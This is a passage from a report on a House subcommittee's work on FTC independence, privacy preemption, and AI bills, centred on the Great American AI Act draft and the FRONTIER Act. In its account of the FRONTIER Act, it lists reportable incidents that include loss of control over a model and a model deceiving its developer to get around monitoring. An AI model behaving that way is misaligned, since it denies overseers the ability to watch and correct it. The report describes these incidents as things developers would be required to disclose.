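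The subcommittee had questioned FTC commissioners in the previous Congress. In April 2023, Slaughter, Bedoya and Lina Khan, then the chair, testified for almost three hours, according to *Overreach, Data Privacy & More* (MacLeod and Hobbs, 2023). The hearing was officially about the agency's budget, including a request for 300 more employees, but members mostly argued about its performance. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner whom Trump later made chair, testified at another budget hearing in July 2024.

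The subcommittee's first hearing after the FTC firings was on online harms to children. Pallone and Schakowsky invited Slaughter as a witness. The Democrats' spokesman said they would concentrate on what had happened at the FTC, while a Republican spokesman said the focus was protecting children, Axios' *FTC firings loom over Hill work to protect kids online* (2025) reported. Slaughter testified that the firings had undermined the agency's work against online harms. Most Republicans avoided the subject, but Bilirakis told Pallone he was open to discussing an oversight hearing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Democrats at House Hearing*.

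Other committees questioned the FTC's leaders about the firings. Ferguson defended the firings before the House Appropriations Committee in May 2025 (Axios, 2025). Lima-Strong (2026) reported in *Transcript* that Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee pressed Ferguson and Mark Meador, another Republican commissioner, on the agency's independence at an oversight hearing on April 15, 2026.

Slaughter and Bedoya also sued. Bedoya later resigned, and a district court dismissed his claims as moot. The same court ordered Slaughter's reinstatement in July 2025, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision about the removal of an earlier FTC commissioner. An appeals court left the order in place, but in September the Supreme Court suspended it and agreed to hear the case.

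On June 29, 2026, the day the House passed the KIDS Act, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 for Trump and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the reasoning. The majority held that the FTC uses executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. It reasoned that the Constitution gives this power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove the people who use it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replied that the Constitution has no clause on removal and that the ruling upset more than a century of practice.

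Congress can still change how the FTC works. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of commissioners, or more than a simple majority, before an agency can act. If Congress also kept the seats divided between the parties, a supermajority rule could let the minority party's commissioners block agency action. But the president could fire those commissioners too, and would probably veto any such bill.

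### Preemption and private lawsuits

Members have disagreed on all three privacy bills about whether federal law should override state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue.

The best argument for preemption is that data constantly crosses state lines, while people's privacy rights depend on where they live. Bilirakis said in June 2026 that 22 states had privacy laws, which leaves residents of the other 28 without one. A national law would protect them too, and a small online shop could follow one set of rules instead of hiring lawyers to track many. A federal minimum that states could exceed would also help those residents, but the shop would still have to follow every stricter state law.

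Opponents answer that preemption takes away existing rights. Pallone said the 2026 bill would stop Maryland from banning the sale of sensitive data and stop Californians from deleting their data from every data broker with one request. Roll Call's *GOP data privacy bill tries again to set national standard* (2026) adds that California gives companies 15 days to respond to an opt-out request and lets people limit the use of their precise location. States can also update their laws faster than Congress can. The main federal law on children's online privacy dates from 1998, and the subcommittee is still trying to revise it.

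Pallone's record suggests that preemption is negotiable. In 2022 he sponsored a bill that displaced most state laws but included strict limits on data collection and a right to sue. The 2026 bill offers Democrats neither, and its preemption is broader. The KIDS Act compromise dropped most of the preemption instead, and is the only one of these bills to have passed the House.

Private lawsuits matter because no agency can investigate every violation. The FTC's 2023 request for 300 more employees suggests that it considered itself short of staff. The right to sue lets people seek compensation when the government is too busy or unwilling to act, and the risk of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to comply.

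The strongest evidence against a private right to sue comes from Illinois, where people can sue over the misuse of fingerprints and face scans without proving financial loss. In 2023 the state's highest court held that a company could be liable for each scan, and the restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it might owe its workers more than $17 billion. Illinois limited such damages the next year. Business groups fear that a federal right to sue would produce similar cases nationwide, with much of the money going to lawyers. To reduce this risk, the 2022 bill allowed compensation for actual harm but no fixed payment per violation.

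The Supreme Court's ruling on the FTC has made it more important who can enforce a privacy law. Under the 2026 bill, only the FTC and state attorneys general could bring cases. A president who wanted to protect a company could now fire commissioners who voted to sue it. That would leave the company's customers dependent on their state's attorney general.

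## How has it dealt with artificial intelligence and other new technology?

Before 2025, the subcommittee usually dealt with AI as part of another subject. In the 117th Congress, the House passed the Consumer Safety Technology Act, which would have had the product safety regulator test AI for tracking injuries. In the 118th, the subcommittee held a hearing on AI and data on October 18, 2023, where Republican leaders argued that a national privacy law was the first step toward regulating AI. The subcommittee also worked on a bill to have the Commerce Department look for weak points in the supply of critical goods, and another to have it promote blockchain, the shared-ledger technology behind cryptocurrencies. Neither bill became law.

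### The 2025 plan and the moratorium on state laws

At the start of the 119th Congress, the full House Energy and Commerce Committee still had no separate agenda for AI. Its *Authorization and Oversight Plan of the Committee on Energy and Commerce* mentions AI three times, always in the part on this subcommittee's subjects. The passage on privacy calls for better consumer protection "without stifling beneficial innovations" such as AI applications. The other two mentions concern AI's value to American manufacturing and the Commerce Department's work on emerging technologies.

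The plan treats most new technology the same way. It says self-driving cars could reduce traffic deaths, and warns against subjecting them to "frivolous litigation and unnecessary regulation." It also promises to explore the FTC's role in emerging technologies, but doesn't mention chatbots. The main harms it raises come from social media, especially algorithms that keep children online, and from Chinese-owned apps that collect Americans' data.

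On May 14, 2025, the full committee voted 30 to 24 for its part of the Republican budget bill. The communications part of that text included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. It would have barred states from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, with some exceptions, such as laws that made AI easier to deploy.

The subcommittee held its hearing on AI regulation a week later, on May 21, too late to influence the committee's vote. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, supported a moratorium because he feared that hundreds of state bills would produce conflicting rules. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of AI companies, opposed removing state protections when Congress had nothing to replace them with. The House passed the budget bill the next morning by a single vote.

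Forty state attorneys general from both parties had already written to Congress to oppose the moratorium. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied it to federal broadband money and then agreed with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee on a five-year version. Blackburn withdrew her support, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Opposition to preemption was probably weaker than that margin, since even Cruz voted for removal after the deal collapsed.

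### Chatbots and children

Energy and Commerce's Oversight and Investigations subcommittee held a hearing on the risks and benefits of chatbots in November 2025. Bills on the subject went to the consumer protection subcommittee, whose December package of children's bills included Erin Houchin's SAFE BOTs Act. The bill would require chatbots to tell minors that they are AI systems and bar them from claiming to be licensed professionals. They would also have to offer crisis resources when a minor brings up suicide and suggest a break after three hours of continuous use.

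The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* counts five major chatbot proposals in Congress, including the SAFE BOTs Act. The GUARD Act would go further and ban companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance, for anyone under 18. The CHAT Act would require a parent's consent instead. Both depend on companies checking users' ages, so adults would also have to prove how old they are. The SAFE BOTs Act would intrude less on adults' privacy, but it would let a 14-year-old use a companion chatbot as long as the required disclosures appear.

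### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan received seats on the subcommittee in 2025. On June 4, 2026, with two more members from each party, they released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It covered subjects from AI education to cybersecurity, and would have required employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor. Its main subject was the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which it defined as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

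The strictest rules applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Such a company would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. It would also have to hire a federally licensed private assessor, called an independent verification organization, to check every six months whether its safeguards were adequate.

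Companies would have 15 days to report a serious safety incident to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The center would run the system with an authorized budget of $100 million a year, compared with its current $15 million, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

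In return, states would lose the power to regulate AI model development for three years. Among the laws affected, Trahan's office named a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarks for AI-generated content. It said that three frontier safety laws, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, would be "federalized", with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal version. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the draft itself did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

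The draft would have spared state laws on how people and companies use AI after its release. It would also have spared product liability lawsuits and general laws on civil rights, consumer privacy, copyright and the workplace. DLA Piper concluded in *US Federal* that state rules on companion chatbots would remain unaffected. However, the boundary between use and development could be hard to apply. A state can require a company to label its chatbot without affecting how the model is developed, but a rule that the chatbot must never encourage self-harm may require the company to train the model differently. The Future of Privacy Forum expected disputes over laws of this kind.

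Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the existing floor for state laws into a "federal ceiling". His group was already running advertisements in Massachusetts against Trahan's position. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought its protections were too weak to justify overriding the states. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* also reported opposition from industry and labor groups. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), although three Democrats had helped release it.

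### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, on July 23, the same six members introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). They kept the frontier safety rules, dropped the workforce and education provisions, and narrowed the preemption.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hire a licensed assessor | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue the previous year | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
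| Who would run the system | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | A new under secretary of commerce for AI security |
| State laws displaced | Those that specifically regulate model development | Those on transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk |
| Length of preemption | Three years | No end date |
| California's training-data law | Displaced | Probably spared |

The duties increase with the size of the developer. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on a new model's capabilities, intended uses and risks by the time it released the model, and tell the government about critical safety incidents. These include the theft of a model, a loss of control over it, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring.

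Developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish and follow a risk plan, pay for a yearly audit of whether they had followed it, and report catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models.

Only the very largest developers would need a licensed assessor, who could see their unredacted records at any time. The assessor would have to judge whether the company's safeguards made a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. This test could be lenient, because a company that expected its model to cure diseases could argue that this benefit outweighed a substantial risk of disaster, and the assessor would have to put a value on both.

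An assessor who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the secretary of commerce. The secretary could then order the company to stop developing, releasing or using the model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and renewal would require a new finding. Companies could challenge an order at a hearing and in court. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

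The bill would make this the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore sue over an informal ban from the White House. But the president can fire the secretary of commerce, so a president who wanted a model stopped could still press the secretary for an order.

Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would preempt state law by barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at state frontier safety laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois. A state might argue that a duty already in force is not "new". States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors from it, and set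 rules for their own agencies.

The preemption is narrower than in the June draft but permanent, unless Congress repeals it. The change won over at least one critic, Nat Purser of AVERI, an organization that works on AI auditing. In a release carried by Capitol Releases, Purser called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date and praised its narrower preemption.

The House referred the bill to Energy and Commerce and to the Science Committee. The June draft had given the lead role to a center inside NIST, which the Science Committee oversees, so the switch to a new under secretary may have strengthened Energy and Commerce's claim. The bill also repeatedly describes its subject as AI in "interstate or foreign commerce", which is close to the first item on this subcommittee's list of responsibilities. The sponsors may have chosen those words mainly for constitutional reasons, but they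 also suit Energy and Commerce, where Obernolte and Trahan sit. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action after referral.

### The eleven AI bills of summer 2026

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by September 17. Most of them probably came from the Science Committee, which approved ten AI bills on June 25. The committee voted 29 to 0 for the best known of these, Obernolte's bill to write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law. Others dealt with preparing federal data for training AI and reporting flaws in AI systems. This subcommittee had no part in that markup.

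The eleventh bill is harder to identify. Saxena's subtitle describes a measure with incident reports and outside audits, which fits the FRONTIER Act, but LegiScan shows that the act had not cleared either of its committees.

Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the Science Committee, wanted the House to vote on the ten bills before the 119th Congress ended. She also complained that Republicans had defeated or ruled out Democratic proposals on subjects such as young people's exposure to AI, according to her office. In early December, the bills had about a month left before they expired with that Congress. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in a House with a Democratic majority.

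The Senate had not moved faster. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. At the end of September, leading AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure Congress could plausibly finish before the election was a fairly weak one on electricity costs.

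### Computer chips

The subcommittee made more progress on hardware, where the two parties disagreed less. On April 15, 2026, it heard from four industry witnesses about semiconductor supply. Bilirakis said that AI accounted for more than half of the industry's revenue and warned that China could disrupt the supply chain, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Industry Leaders Urge Congress to Boost Chip Policy to Win AI Race*.

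A hearing on June 30 covered bills on AI, robotics, quantum computing and chips. One was the Memory Chip Competitiveness Assessment Act, which would have the Commerce Department study memory chip shortages and prices. Memory chips store the data that a computer's processors work on, and AI data centers need very large numbers of them.

The subcommittee took up that bill again at its September 1 markup and approved it by voice vote. House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Markup of 12 Bills, Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade* (2026) also lists the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, the Chip EQUIP Act and the American Quantum Competitiveness Act. Pallone welcomed the bipartisan bills on the agenda, including those to strengthen American competitiveness. A study of memory chips is much easier to support than a rule about who may regulate AI, because the study takes no power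 from the states and costs the companies little.

### One national rule or many state rules

Supporters of a national rule argue that a company trains one model for the whole country, so if California and New York require different tests, it has to run both, and a third state can add another. Scott Peters, a California Democrat and a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". Congressman Jay Obernolte says developers need "clear rules of the road" (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

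The argument is convincing for model training, but it overstates how much the existing state laws differ. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the June draft closely tracked the laws of California, New York and Illinois. One difference is that California gives companies 15 days to report most critical incidents, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. A company could meet all three deadlines by reporting within 72 hours.

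As with privacy, a national rule would also cover people in states without their own rules. No single state could easily create a licensing system for assessors or halt a dangerous model nationwide. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the FRONTIER Act, also likes that the bill would leave technical judgments to specialist assessors instead of writing detailed standards into law. But Congress could do all of this and still let states add their own requirements.

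Those who want states to remain free to regulate AI point to Congress's record. Carson argues that state lawmakers have stepped in on technology for two decades while Congress has stalled. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the states as "laboratories of democracy" trying different approaches to AI. The sponsors of the federal bills borrowed much of their content from state laws, which supports this view. If the 2025 moratorium had become law, states could not have enforced most of the rules that Obernolte and Trahan later used as a model.

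The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from filling a gap it leaves. Its duties apply only to developers of models above the 10^26 threshold, which the under secretary could raise but not lower, while its preemption applies to AI developers of any size. If a small company's biology model fell below the threshold but could help someone design a dangerous virus, the bill would not require the company to send the federal government a safety report, and its state could not require one by law.
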